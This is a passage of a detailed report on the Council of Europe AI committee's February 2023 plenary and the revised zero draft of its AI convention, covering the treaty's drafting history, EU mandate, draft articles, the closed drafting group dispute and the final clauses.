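# The fourth plenary of the Council of Europe's Committee on AI (February 2023) and the revised zero draft of the AI convention

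## What was the Committee on AI, and how did the draft reach its fourth plenary?

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) held its fourth plenary at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg from 1 to 3 February 2023. The CAI was negotiating a treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It worked on the preamble and the last two chapters, and told its staff to publish the working text, the "revised zero draft". A zero draft is a text that a chair proposes to start discussion, before the negotiators have agreed on anything. The finished treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and is, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, the first legally binding international treaty in its field.

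### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and has 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, though people often confuse the two. Its members include all 27 EU states, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia was a member until 16 March 2022, which is why older documents list 47 members. The organisation is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, mentions two of its treaties on digital matters that countries outside Europe have also joined: the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and Convention 108+ on data protection.

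A Council of Europe treaty starts in the Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat. The ministers set up a committee of government experts to write the text and give it terms of reference. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, gives an opinion on the text. The ministers then adopt the treaty and open it for signature, and each state decides whether to join. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the CAI finished the text of the AI treaty in March 2024, the Assembly gave its opinion on 16 April, and the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

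The resulting obligations fall on states, which have to carry them out through their own law. In *EU participates actively in Council of Europe negotiations* (2023), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) contrasts this with an EU regulation, which applies directly in all 27 EU countries.

States outside Europe can join too, if the treaty allows it. Global Partners Digital (2022), a civil society group that attended the talks, cited the Budapest Convention as the precedent, since the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are parties to it. Council of Europe officials had the same model in mind. At the CAI's second plenary, Jan Kleijssen, then the director responsible for information society, spoke of a "window of opportunity" for standards with global reach. He warned that states that respect neither democracy nor human rights might otherwise set the benchmark, according to the Council of Europe's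 *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session. If the aim was a treaty that the United States or Japan might sign, it made sense to include them in the negotiations while the text could still change.

### From CAHAI to the CAI

An earlier body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), did the preparatory work. Its mandate ran from 11 September 2019 to 31 December 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019). CAHAI had to determine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

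The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) factsheet lists 129 representatives on CAHAI: 47 from member states, 6 from observer states, 24 from the Council's own bodies, 9 from international organisations, 26 from internet companies, and 17 from human rights, civil society and academic organisations. Only the member states could take decisions, but as Hoxtell notes, the others could send written comments and sit in the working groups.

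CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 made the case for a new binding treaty. A consultation in spring 2021 drew more than 200 participants. Most backed a binding treaty, but they disagreed on whether to regulate companies directly and how strong enforcement should be. Some from industry and the technical community feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation. On 3 December 2021 CAHAI delivered its final paper, a list of possible elements for a treaty. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), CAHAI wanted a method for sorting AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk, with a ban on the last category. It also wanted people to have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and a right to choose a human instead.

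The CAI took over on 1 January 2022. Its original terms of reference, set out in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), called for an "appropriate legal framework" that could include a binding instrument. On 30 June 2022, the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to "proceed speedily" with a legally binding text, focused on general principles and open to non-member states. It left open whether this would be a convention or a framework convention, which sets general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The choice was still open in early 2023, which is why the working title, "[Framework] Convention", had square brackets.

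The CAI first met in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022 (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2022) and elected its officers there. The Chair was Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. He worked with a nine-member steering group, the Bureau, and a Secretariat of Council of Europe staff, budgeted at one and a half posts.

### Who could vote and who could only speak

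Under the terms of reference, the CAI's members were the governments of the 46 member states. Each had one vote, however many people it sent.

*Participants* could attend and speak but not vote. They included the Council of Europe's own bodies, the European Union, organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO, and the Council's five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States).

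*Observers* had no vote either. The terms of reference listed Israel, the European network of national human rights institutions, a group of partner internet companies, and about twenty civil society, professional, business and academic organisations, from Human Rights Watch to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Others could apply. The member states' heads of delegation heard the candidates in closed session and admitted two organisations in September 2022 and four more in January 2023.

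"Observer" meant different things at the Council of Europe and in the CAI. The United States was an observer state at the Council of Europe, which made it a "participant" in the CAI. Israel did not have that standing, so it was an "observer" in the CAI, on the same list as the NGOs. The difference was slight in practice, since neither could vote and both paid their own expenses. The Council of Europe did not always keep to this distinction. The attendance list for the second plenary, in its *List of Decisions* (2022), puts all six countries under one heading as observer states to the CAI. ICC (2022) grouped them the same way in its report on the meeting.

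In September 2022 the CAI handed the writing of the text to a Drafting Group open only to potential Parties to the treaty, which included Israel and Canada but excluded NGOs.

The September attendance list also gives some idea of how interested each government was. It includes eight people from the United States, from the State, Justice and Defense departments, more than from any member state. Canada and Japan had seven each, Israel three, and Mexico and Germany one each. The Holy See and four member states sent nobody. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) mentions the United States, Canada, Mexico and Israel among those attending in January 2023, and says the European Commission was active.

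Neither the Commission nor the United States had a vote, but Hoxtell concludes from interviews that they dominated the negotiations as a whole.

### The European Union's late start

The EU came to these talks with its own AI law unfinished. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, a regulation with detailed rules for AI systems across the EU, in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member governments were still negotiating it in 2022. A treaty on the same subject, on a faster schedule, could limit their choices.

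On 18 August 2022, the Commission asked the EU's member governments to let it negotiate the convention for the Union. Under the EU treaties, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. This test covers foreseeable EU law as well as existing law, so it included the AI Act, and the Commission found a "very significant overlap" between the Act and the zero draft. The Commission also wanted the treaty to include a disconnection clause, which would let EU states keep applying EU law among themselves.

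That same August, according to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further in the negotiations. The civil liberties group Statewatch quotes the report in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The evidence for the letter is a press report, but the official record fits it well. At the September plenary, the EU delegation announced that until there was a mandate, neither the Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the draft, though they could ask questions. That left 27 of the 46 voting members without an official position during the first reading.

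Hoxtell's interviewees say that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, while the meeting report gives only the legal explanation. Both may well be true, since the legal obstacle was real and the delay was convenient. Civil society organisations in the CAI objected at the time and, in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, urged the EU not to hold up the treaty for the sake of the AI Act.

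Some of the delay came from an argument inside the EU about national security, which the AI Act excluded but the zero draft did not. In October the Czech government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, offered two versions of the mandate in the Council's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Option A affirmed that national security was each state's sole responsibility and did not require the treaty's scope to match the Act's. Under Option B, the Commission would have to get national security excluded from the treaty.

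The governments adopted the mandate on 21 November 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) contains the national security language of Option A. It is narrower than the Commission had requested, since it covers only matters within the Union's exclusive competence. Member states kept their own seats at the talks and had to support the Union's negotiator.

The mandate did not solve the timing problem. In early 2023 the EU expected agreement on the convention by November and adoption of the AI Act by the end of the year. On that schedule, the Commission would have to agree to a treaty consistent with the AI Act before the Act's wording was final.

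### From the June draft to the February plenary

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Date on the first zero draft |
| 21–23 September 2022 | Second plenary: first reading of the draft |
| 21 November 2022 | EU governments adopt the negotiating mandate |
| 5 January 2023 | The Bureau examines a revised draft |
| 6 January 2023 | Date on the revised zero draft |
| 11–13 January 2023 | Third plenary: the CAI accepts the revised draft as its basis for work |
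| 1–3 February 2023 | Fourth plenary: the CAI orders publication |
| Early February 2023 | The revised draft becomes public |

The September reading covered the preamble and the first four chapters, but not the final clauses. The CAI had planned to meet again from 23 to 25 November. Several delegations asked for more time, citing scheduling conflicts and the need to coordinate positions at home, and the EU promised to clarify its internal position as soon as possible. The meeting was moved to January. The EU mandate came on 21 November, two days before the original start date.

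Meanwhile the Secretariat rewrote the draft, using the written comments and the September discussion. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2023), the Bureau reviewed the new draft online on 5 January and ordered that it be distributed, with amendments, before the next plenary. The finished document is dated 6 January, and the third plenary opened on 11 January.

Delegations therefore had almost no time to study it, and Schneider said he regretted this. He asked whether the text, and in particular the order of its chapters, could serve as the starting point from the fourth plenary onwards, but did not ask for comments on substance. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session records that the CAI agreed, "without prejudice" to anyone's position on the changes or on the earlier version. The January decision was thus procedural, and no government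 endorsed any of the articles by agreeing to it.

The revised zero draft is dated 6 January 2023 but was not made public that day. The instruction to publish it appears in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) from the fourth plenary, dated 3 February, and Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, puts publication at the beginning of February. The zero draft that Statewatch put online in January was the June 2022 version.

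The CAI was short of time by its February session. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the fourth plenary notes that Claudia Luciani, a Council of Europe director, reminded delegates that negotiations were due to end by September 2023. The terms of reference required the finished convention by 15 November 2023. HUDERIA, the non-binding method for assessing the risks and impact of AI systems, was on a separate track and due by the end of 2024. The terms of reference provided for four plenaries in 2023, two of which had been used by the end of February, and the Drafting Group had not yet started on Chapters I to VI, which covered the scope, principles and rights. The CAI missed both deadlines for the convention. It held six plenaries in 2023 and needed two more in 2024 to finish the text.

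## What did the revised zero draft say, and what had changed since June 2022?

Chapters I to VI contained most of what the treaty would require of states, but the Drafting Group had not yet started on them in February 2023. They make up 26 of the 38 articles in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), many of them a single sentence long.

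### Definitions

Article 2 defines an AI system as any algorithmic system that uses statistical or other mathematical methods to do things people commonly associate with human intelligence, and that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment. Its examples include prediction, classification and translation. The definition also refers to "the domestic law of each Party", so the same software might count as AI in one country but not in another.

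A *provider* develops an AI system to put it into service, and a *user* runs one in its own name or under its own authority. When a benefits office runs an AI system, the office is the user and the person applying for the benefit is a *subject*. A subject is any person or company whose human rights or connected legal rights the system affects.

### The duties, chapter by chapter

Chapter II deals with public authorities. Article 5 applies when an AI system substantially informs a decision by a public authority, or by a private body acting for one. The state must then ensure that this use is fully compatible with its human rights obligations. Any resulting interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate public interest. Article 6 requires measures to minimise unlawful harm from "inappropriate" uses of AI by public authorities.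 Article 7 protects democratic institutions and the courts. It contains the chapter's only compulsory prior assessment, which applies only when AI is used to help write or revise the rules on the roles of the executive, the judiciary and other democratic institutions.

Chapter III covers AI in "essential areas", an open list that includes health, housing, education, employment, finance and the media. Under Article 8, such uses must comply with national and international law "insofar as these require" public and private actors to respect human rights. Article 8 therefore obliges a bank or a landlord to respect a particular right only if existing law already does. Articles 9 to 11 protect people's ability to make informed decisions free from manipulation, fair access to public debate, and public health and the environment.

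Chapter IV sets out principles of equality, privacy, accountability and legal liability, transparency and oversight, and safety. Article 17 adds controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test systems under supervision. Article 18 has the softest wording, requiring states only to "strive" to ensure public discussion of AI and to "encourage and promote" digital literacy.

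Chapter V sets out the rights of individuals. Article 19 requires a system for recording relevant uses of AI and, where appropriate, telling the people concerned, with enough information for them to contest the decision. It also requires effective ways to obtain redress. Article 20 provides a right to human review when an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights. People also have a right to know when they are interacting with a machine and, where appropriate, to choose a human instead. Article 21 allows states to restrict all these rights by law if this is necessary and proportionate for a legitimate public interest.

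In Chapter VI, on risk, Article 24 requires states to give providers and users guidance on identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessments should focus on riskier contexts, include the perspective of the people affected, and continue throughout the system's life. Article 25 requires providers and users to take "sufficient" preventive measures and keep records, and Article 26 requires training. Article 24(3) requires each state to allow for a moratorium or ban on certain applications, which the draft does not name, where its competent authority considers this appropriate and necessary.

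The phrase "in accordance with its domestic law" occurs ten times in these six chapters, once each in the articles on equality, oversight, safety and sandboxes, and twice each in Articles 19, 20 and 24. It can be read generously, as letting each state choose its own legal route to a common result, or more loosely, as requiring no more of a state than its law already provides. Article 1 counts against the looser reading, because it obliges each Party to take the necessary measures in its legislation to give effect to the treaty. But the draft sets no minimum for what national law must contain, which leaves plenty of room for argument.

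### A refused welfare benefit

Suppose a woman applies to her city for a housing benefit. The city runs her application through software that estimates the likelihood of fraud, a caseworker sees a high score, and the city turns her down. The city is the user, the company that built the software is the provider, and the woman is the subject.

Article 5 applies because the score substantially informed a decision by a public authority. The state must ensure that this use of the software respects human rights and that any interference with them is lawful and necessary. It must also ensure data protection, equality, oversight and legal liability under Chapter IV. Under Article 25, the city and the company must take sufficient measures against the risks and document those measures. Article 7 does not require an assessment before the city starts using the software, because housing benefits are unrelated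 to the roles of the executive and the courts.

The woman can demand a human review if the refusal affects her human rights, and she can seek redress for unlawful harm to those rights. Her right to know that she is dealing with a machine helps her little here, because she dealt with a caseworker while the software ran in the background. She depends on Article 19 to learn about the score, but it requires the state to ensure she is told only "where appropriate". If nobody tells her, she may never think to ask for a review.

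The draft also does not define "substantially", so the city could argue that the caseworker would have refused her anyway. It gives the reviewer no explicit power to overturn the decision and sets no deadline. A housing benefit is not obviously a matter of human rights, so she might have to connect it to the protection of property, for example, before she could rely on Article 20. Article 5(a) mentions systems that inform decisions but, unlike Article 20, not systems that take them. Its wording therefore leaves out fully automated refusals, though the Chair probably did not intend this.

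### What changed from the June draft

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had 28 articles and an appendix. The main differences are as follows.

| Matter | June 2022 draft | Revised zero draft |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Some practices banned outright (Art. 14) | States must be able to impose bans (Art. 24) |
| Risk levels | "Significant" and "unacceptable" (Arts. 12–13) | None |
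| Reducing risk | "All necessary" measures for significant-risk systems (Art. 12) | "Sufficient" measures, with no risk threshold (Art. 25) |
| HUDERIA | Model in an appendix, binding on Parties (Art. 11) | No appendix |
| AI in the public sector | Legal basis and prior check of necessity and proportionality (Art. 6) | Human rights test where AI substantially informs a decision (Art. 5) |
| Telling people that AI played a part in a decision | Required (Art. 7) | Required "where appropriate" (Art. 19) |
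| Essential services | No separate chapter | Chapter III (Arts. 8–11) |

The benefit applicant would have been better informed under the June text. Article 7 required the state to ensure that she learned of the AI system's part in the decision. It also mentioned a right of access to the records and, where appropriate, an explanation in plain language. Human review covered decisions affecting "legal rights and interests", which would plainly have included a housing benefit. But national law governed how people could exercise these rights, and Article 8 allowed restrictions on many grounds, including the country's economic well-being. The revised draft replaced those grounds with "a legitimate public interest", which is hardly narrower.

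The old Article 14 had three bans. The first barred public authorities from using biometrics, such as facial images, "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals". The second barred public and private bodies from social scoring that determines access to essential services and leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context disadvantage. The third barred public authorities from any other use of AI that is incompatible with democratic values, has no legitimate aim and is unnecessary.

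It is unclear whether the first ban covered all biometric identification or only the identification of emotions. At the September plenary, according to the Council of Europe's report, the Chair and the Secretariat referred to "potentially prohibited" practices such as "certain emotion recognition and social scoring techniques". This wording suggests the narrower reading and some room to negotiate the bans.

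The revised draft kept the general power to ban a system but dropped two conditions on its use. Under the old Article 13, a state could impose a moratorium or ban only after finding an unacceptable risk on an objective basis, and only if nothing else would reduce that risk. The change would have made it easier for governments to ban a system, but the new text no longer required them to enforce any ban.

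Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the reasons for dropping the risk levels are not on record because the talks were confidential. She calls the two zero drafts "largely similar in content" and dates the substantive changes to the next published draft, of July 2023, which dropped the concepts of provider, user and subject along with the specific rights. That understates the January revision, which had already removed the bans and the risk levels.

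Stoyanova also argues that a treaty without risk levels is not necessarily weaker, since classification can let systems avoid stricter rules. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a system used in examining asylum claims can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task. This is a good argument against assuming that the AI Act protects people better, but a less persuasive defence of the January changes, because the June draft applied its general principles to every AI system within its scope and imposed the extra duties for risky systems in addition.

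While some changes weakened the text, others extended its protections. The June draft placed its protections against manipulation and for fair public debate in an article on significant-risk systems. The revised draft moved them to Articles 9 and 10, which are not limited to those systems. It also added a duty to make the safeguards accessible to people with disabilities.

The definition of AI also changed. The June draft's definition had started from a "machine-based system" that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The finished treaty returned to that approach, and Stoyanova notes that its definition matches the AI Act's.

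The preamble lost its examples of harm, which included unrestricted mass surveillance, information distortion, unlawful electoral interference and digital exclusion. The new version mentions only the general risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also no longer calls for a "proper balance" between human rights and economic, security and other interests, though states should still take those interests into account. A preamble creates no duties, but it can influence how people interpret the articles.

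### HUDERIA leaves the treaty

HUDERIA was supposed to identify the systems that posed a significant risk. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes a process that begins with questions about the context in which an organisation will use a system. These questions are based partly on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. If the answers suggest no significant risk, the process ends. Otherwise the organisation consults the people whom the system may affect, assesses its impact, and plans how to reduce any harm. It repeats the exercise at intervals during the system's life.

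The June draft required each Party to adopt a methodology based on the model in the appendix, but the appendix still contained only the words "Under development". The Secretariat chose an appendix because it would be easier to update. The Parties could revise it by unanimous agreement among themselves, while the Committee of Ministers had to approve any amendment to the articles and every Party had to accept it.

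In January 2023, Statewatch published a confidential Council of Europe draft of the methodology, which lists "access to and provision of public benefits" as a sensitive area. The housing benefit software could therefore have counted as a significant risk, and the June draft would have required the city and its supplier to take all necessary measures to reduce it. But the methodology left much to each state, including the formula for combining the gravity, scope and likelihood of a possible harm.

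The Bureau discussed the methodology on 4 November 2022. In the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022), dated 28 November, Schneider suggested taking it out of the treaty. The treaty would contain a general obligation to carry out an assessment with defined steps. HUDERIA would become separate, non-binding guidance, and a practical model would help states apply it.

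The Council of Europe's report shows that the CAI agreed to the separation at its January 2023 plenary but left open whether HUDERIA would be a recommendation, a guideline or something else. The revised zero draft already had no appendix by then.

The revised draft did not fully carry out Schneider's plan. Article 24 requires states to provide guidance on assessments and describes what they should contain, but the draft expressly requires only the narrow assessment that a public authority carries out under Article 7. Article 25 seems to presuppose that providers and users will conduct their own assessments.

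The CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology on 28 November 2024. It has no legal effect, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) published it in April 2026 with practical materials for its first step, the context-based risk analysis.

### What governments and companies had asked for

Some of the changes match requests in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which contains written comments from seven member states, Japan, two companies and other bodies.

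Sweden asked why providers and users had to take "all necessary" measures rather than, for instance, "sufficient" ones. The revised draft uses "sufficient". Sweden also asked why the Chair had chosen those particular practices for a ban, given that the draft explanatory report called them only "a few examples". Malta agreed that social scoring needed regulation, but objected on principle to restricting the use of AI in an activity instead of the activity itself.

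Japan listed 16 paragraphs as too ambitious and doubted that they were feasible. The list included all three bans, which disappeared from the revised draft. But it also included the four paragraphs on national supervisory authorities, three of which remained almost unchanged.

Microsoft complained that the prior check on public-sector AI could extend to email and spreadsheets, and wanted to limit it to systems that inform decisions or actions affecting human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The new Article 5 has a similar limit, which Stoyanova considers a dilution because the June draft had assumed that any public use of AI interferes with human rights. Microsoft had also asked for safeguards that concentrated on higher-risk systems and for a definition closer to the OECD's, but the revised draft moved away from both.

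Türkiye found the June draft too general and wanted the CAI to bring back CAHAI's detailed work, especially on risk levels and bans. The Chair and the Secretariat instead removed the little detail the draft had.

Schneider told the January plenary that the revised draft reflected comments from all delegations, including observers. Since the comments contradicted one another, the draft cannot have followed all of them. The compilation shows that several changes had supporters, but not whose comments, if anyone's, were decisive. It contains no comments from most member states, and delegations also spoke at the September meeting.

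### Global Partners Digital's assessment

*First thoughts on the revised zero draft*, which Global Partners Digital (GPD) published on 20 April 2023, calls the draft a step in the right direction. It praises the references to existing human rights treaties, the agreement with OECD and UNESCO principles, and the right to know that one is interacting with an AI system. The draft partly supports this praise, but GPD does not mention that national law qualifies the right, or that Article 21 allows states to restrict it.

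GPD's main criticism, that the revised draft has no outright prohibitions and no categories of high-risk systems, is correct. GPD worked only from public documents and presents the omission as a departure from CAHAI's final paper. The Chair had also proposed specific bans in the June 2022 draft and then withdrew them, which makes the criticism stronger.

GPD also objects that states would have too much discretion, citing the article that leaves supervision to national authorities. Article 24 is better evidence, because it lets each state decide what to ban and how to frame its guidance. GPD calls for independent oversight both nationally and at the Council of Europe, and for cooperation with human rights bodies and civil society. The draft already required national supervisory authorities to be independent and impartial, but it did not provide for an independent body at the Council of Europe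 or require the national authorities to work with anyone outside government.

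## What did the fourth plenary do, and why was the drafting closed to outsiders?

Global Partners Digital could attend the CAI's plenary sessions, but not the closed meetings of the Drafting Group, where governments wrote the treaty text. The CAI had confirmed the rule closing these meetings less than three weeks before the fourth plenary, after a dispute over who had asked for the rule and whether the CAI had ever agreed to it.

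### The proposal of September 2022

According to the ICC, which had a representative at the September 2022 plenary, the US delegation proposed a drafting group made up solely of potential Parties, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. The ICC says that the CAI never formally approved the proposal by consensus, but that the minutes presented it as approved.

The news outlet Euractiv gave a similar account on 17 January 2023, in a story that Statewatch quotes. It reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Its anonymous sources said the United States had pressured the Secretariat, since the Council of Europe hoped the US would sign the treaty.

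The official documents present the matter as settled. The Council of Europe's list of decisions, dated 23 September 2022, the last day of the meeting, includes the decision to set up a Drafting Group of potential Parties. Its final item records that the CAI adopted the list. In the fuller report, the Secretariat wrote, without naming any country, that "some Delegations" preferred a smaller drafting group and that others wanted several working groups in parallel. The CAI adopted that report, with amendments, in January 2023.

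These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. International committees often decide without a vote. The chair sums up, nobody objects, and the staff record a decision. An observer expecting something more formal could easily have missed it, and ICC's own report on the September session, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, does not mention a drafting group. The governments accepted the written decision in both September and January, so the Secretariat probably did not make it up.

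The evidence that the United States made the proposal is fairly good, because the ICC was present and nothing in the official record contradicts it. The evidence of pressure on the Secretariat is much weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources in a single news story.

### The observers' protest

Six organisations wrote to Schneider to object: AlgorithmWatch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and CINGO, the body that represents international NGOs within the Council of Europe. They asked for seats in the Drafting Group, or at least permission to observe. They repeated the request to observe at the January plenary, where CINGO pointed to its special status at the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's report, four member states' delegations supported closer observation. The ICC mentions Slovenia and Austria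 among the states that wanted to draw on outside expertise.

Schneider replied that the CAI had already taken its decision in September, so its voting members only had to consider whether to revise it. This meant that those who wanted a change had to win agreement for it. If the ICC is right that there was no earlier decision, the supporters of a closed group should have had to win agreement instead.

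He also defended the rule. Civil society, academics and industry had been heavily involved in CAHAI's preparatory work, he said, and the Council of Europe's tradition of consulting outsiders did not mean opening every step of a negotiation to them. He proposed holding a plenary before and after every Drafting Group meeting. Observers could suggest wording at the first plenary, and would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within days of the drafting session. They could then comment again up to and during the next plenary.

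The CAI endorsed this procedure and upheld the September decision, so the closed group now had clear approval, whatever had happened then. The ICC says the discussion changed direction when the UK and the EU suggested keeping the rule, after which the other countries unanimously agreed. The EU's view probably carried the most weight, since its 27 members, including Slovenia and Austria, had to support the Union's negotiator.

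Under Schneider's procedure, observers would see each new version of the text, but they would not hear the governments argue over it. They might never learn which government had asked for a change or what it had offered in return. The same limits applied to businesses, including Microsoft and Meta, which attended the January plenary. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which summarises Euractiv's story, overstates the observers' loss by saying that they would not see the final text before the plenary adopted it.

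Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argue against the closed group in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They blame "non-Member States" for the decision and say the Council of Europe followed the wrong precedent, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which was mainly about cooperation between police forces. They write that civil society took part when the organisation modernised its data protection convention, and helped shape the result. This comparison is their best argument, because it suggests that the Council of Europe could write a treaty on digital rights more openly. They also say that the decision violated the CAI's terms of reference, but do not cite a clause.

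On 28 January, four days before the fourth plenary, seven observer organisations issued a joint statement on the treaty. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* lists the signatories, which included CINGO, Global Partners Digital and the consumer organisation BEUC, which had been an observer for barely two weeks. In the statement, published as Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), the organisations urge the CAI to use CAHAI's final paper as its baseline. They mention that they are not part of the Drafting Group, but by then their focus was on what it should write.

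### The leaks

Schneider opened the February plenary by calling recent breaches of confidentiality unacceptable, according to the Council of Europe's report. The breaches included references to the positions of particular delegations. He said that delegates had to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public" and that the aim was not to curtail transparency.

The Secretariat had responded to the leaks by raising the classification of CAI documents from "restricted" to "confidential". It explained the legal consequences to the delegates but did not set them out in the report. The Council of Europe's *Draft Agenda* (2023), dated 17 January, still marks the working papers as "restricted", so the change probably came in the second half of January.

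In the published record, neither Schneider nor the Secretariat identified the leaks. Two publications fit the description, although linking them to the leaks is an inference. Euractiv's story of 17 January attributed a position to the United States, and about a week later Statewatch published the restricted June 2022 draft online with several governments' written comments. A third possibility is *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an article by an academic group that had obtained the draft of 6 January. The article is undated, so the group may have obtained the draft only after its official release.

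Stricter confidentiality may also explain why GPD used only public documents for its April assessment.

### The final clauses

The plenary then turned to the final clauses, which determine who can join a treaty, when it takes effect and how it relates to other law. The Drafting Group had prepared a new version of these clauses in January, but it is not public. The closest guide to it is the Council of Europe's draft of 6 January, and the meeting report uses that draft's article numbers.

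The delegates agreed on amendments, subject to "scrutiny reservations", which allow a government to check the wording at home and reopen it later. The Drafting Group then rewrote the chapter in closed session. The Secretariat listed the disputed points, but not who took which side or what the amendments were. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, is the first public evidence of the results. It followed the first reading of all the chapters.

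Article 30(2) was the disconnection clause that the Commission had wanted. It let EU members apply EU rules among themselves, provided they respected the treaty's purpose and applied the treaty fully towards the other Parties. The clause avoided the risk that EU states would have to follow two sets of rules among themselves, but it also meant that the other Parties risked joining a treaty that mattered little inside its largest bloc.

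The delegates discussed whom the clause would affect. The July draft kept the exemption but dropped both conditions. The finished treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, restored both conditions and extended the exemption to other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. According to the explanatory report, these are countries that take part in the EU's internal market.

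Under Article 32, two Parties that disagreed about the treaty and could not resolve the matter through the follow-up body had to seek a peaceful settlement. They could go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only if both agreed. Some delegates wondered whether the article was necessary. The EU had a particular problem with it, because EU law does not allow member states to take disputes over EU law to an outside court. The July draft contained an exception for them, in square brackets because the CAI had not agreed on it. The finished treaty omits the exception and the references to arbitration and the International Court of Justice. It requires only negotiation or other peaceful means, which changes little, since going to court was already optional in the draft.

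Article 33(1) of the draft would open the convention for signature by the Council of Europe's member states, the EU and "non-member States which have participated in its elaboration". The delegates discussed how to describe this last group. Countries in it could sign as soon as the treaty opened, while other non-members would have to wait for an invitation. Taking part in the negotiations was therefore valuable even without a vote. The final treaty kept this wording, and the explanatory report lists 11 non-members that qualified, which are the six on the CAI's attendance list in September 2022 plus Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay.

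**Entry into force (Article 33(3)).** A state that signs a treaty is normally not bound by it until it also ratifies it. The draft required six ratifications, including at least four by Council of Europe member states, and would have taken effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The finished treaty is easier to bring into force because it requires only five ratifications, including at least three by member states. In both versions, at most two of the required ratifications can come from outside the Council of Europe's membership.

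The July draft already had the lower threshold, so the CAI settled on it within five months of the plenary. The delegates had also asked how to count the signatures. A footnote in the July draft left open how to treat the EU, which can join alongside its own members. The finished treaty has no special rule for this.

Under Article 34, once the treaty was in force, the Committee of Ministers could invite other countries to join, but only with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties, so each Party, including any non-European one, would have a veto. A Party could use it to block a government it considered hostile to human rights, but a single objection could also keep a country out of a treaty intended to be global. The February discussion was about what to call the countries joining in this way. The veto is still in the finished treaty.

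The delegates also discussed Article 35, which lets a Party specify the territories where the treaty applies, and the terms for future Parties in Article 38 on notifications. The Secretariat's list does not include Article 36, which banned reservations (declarations that let a state opt out of part of a treaty). The July draft put that ban in brackets. The finished treaty allows one reservation, for federal states whose central governments cannot impose every obligation on their regions.

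### The preamble

The meeting report's descriptions of the preamble show that its paragraph numbers run two ahead of those in the published text, so its paragraph 10 is the eighth published paragraph. That paragraph names only two human rights treaties, the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and some delegations wanted to add others. The July draft added the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and the European Social Charter.

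The next paragraph said that the AI convention would "complement" these treaties and fill any legal gaps. The delegates discussed how to reword it. The language was awkward for Canada or Japan, which would be signing a supplement to the European Convention on Human Rights without being parties to it. By July the paragraph said only that the AI convention addressed the specific challenges arising from AI.

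In the last paragraph, the Parties opposed "unlawful and irresponsible" uses of AI. Some delegations found this one-sided and wanted to mention beneficial uses. The July draft has a new paragraph on AI's potential to protect human rights and three competing versions of the passage on misuse. One condemns the use of AI for repression "by some States".

Delegations also proposed changes to paragraphs 5 and 6. If the numbering is consistent, these are the third and fourth paragraphs of the published text, which cover the promise and risks of AI.

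### Follow-up and supervision

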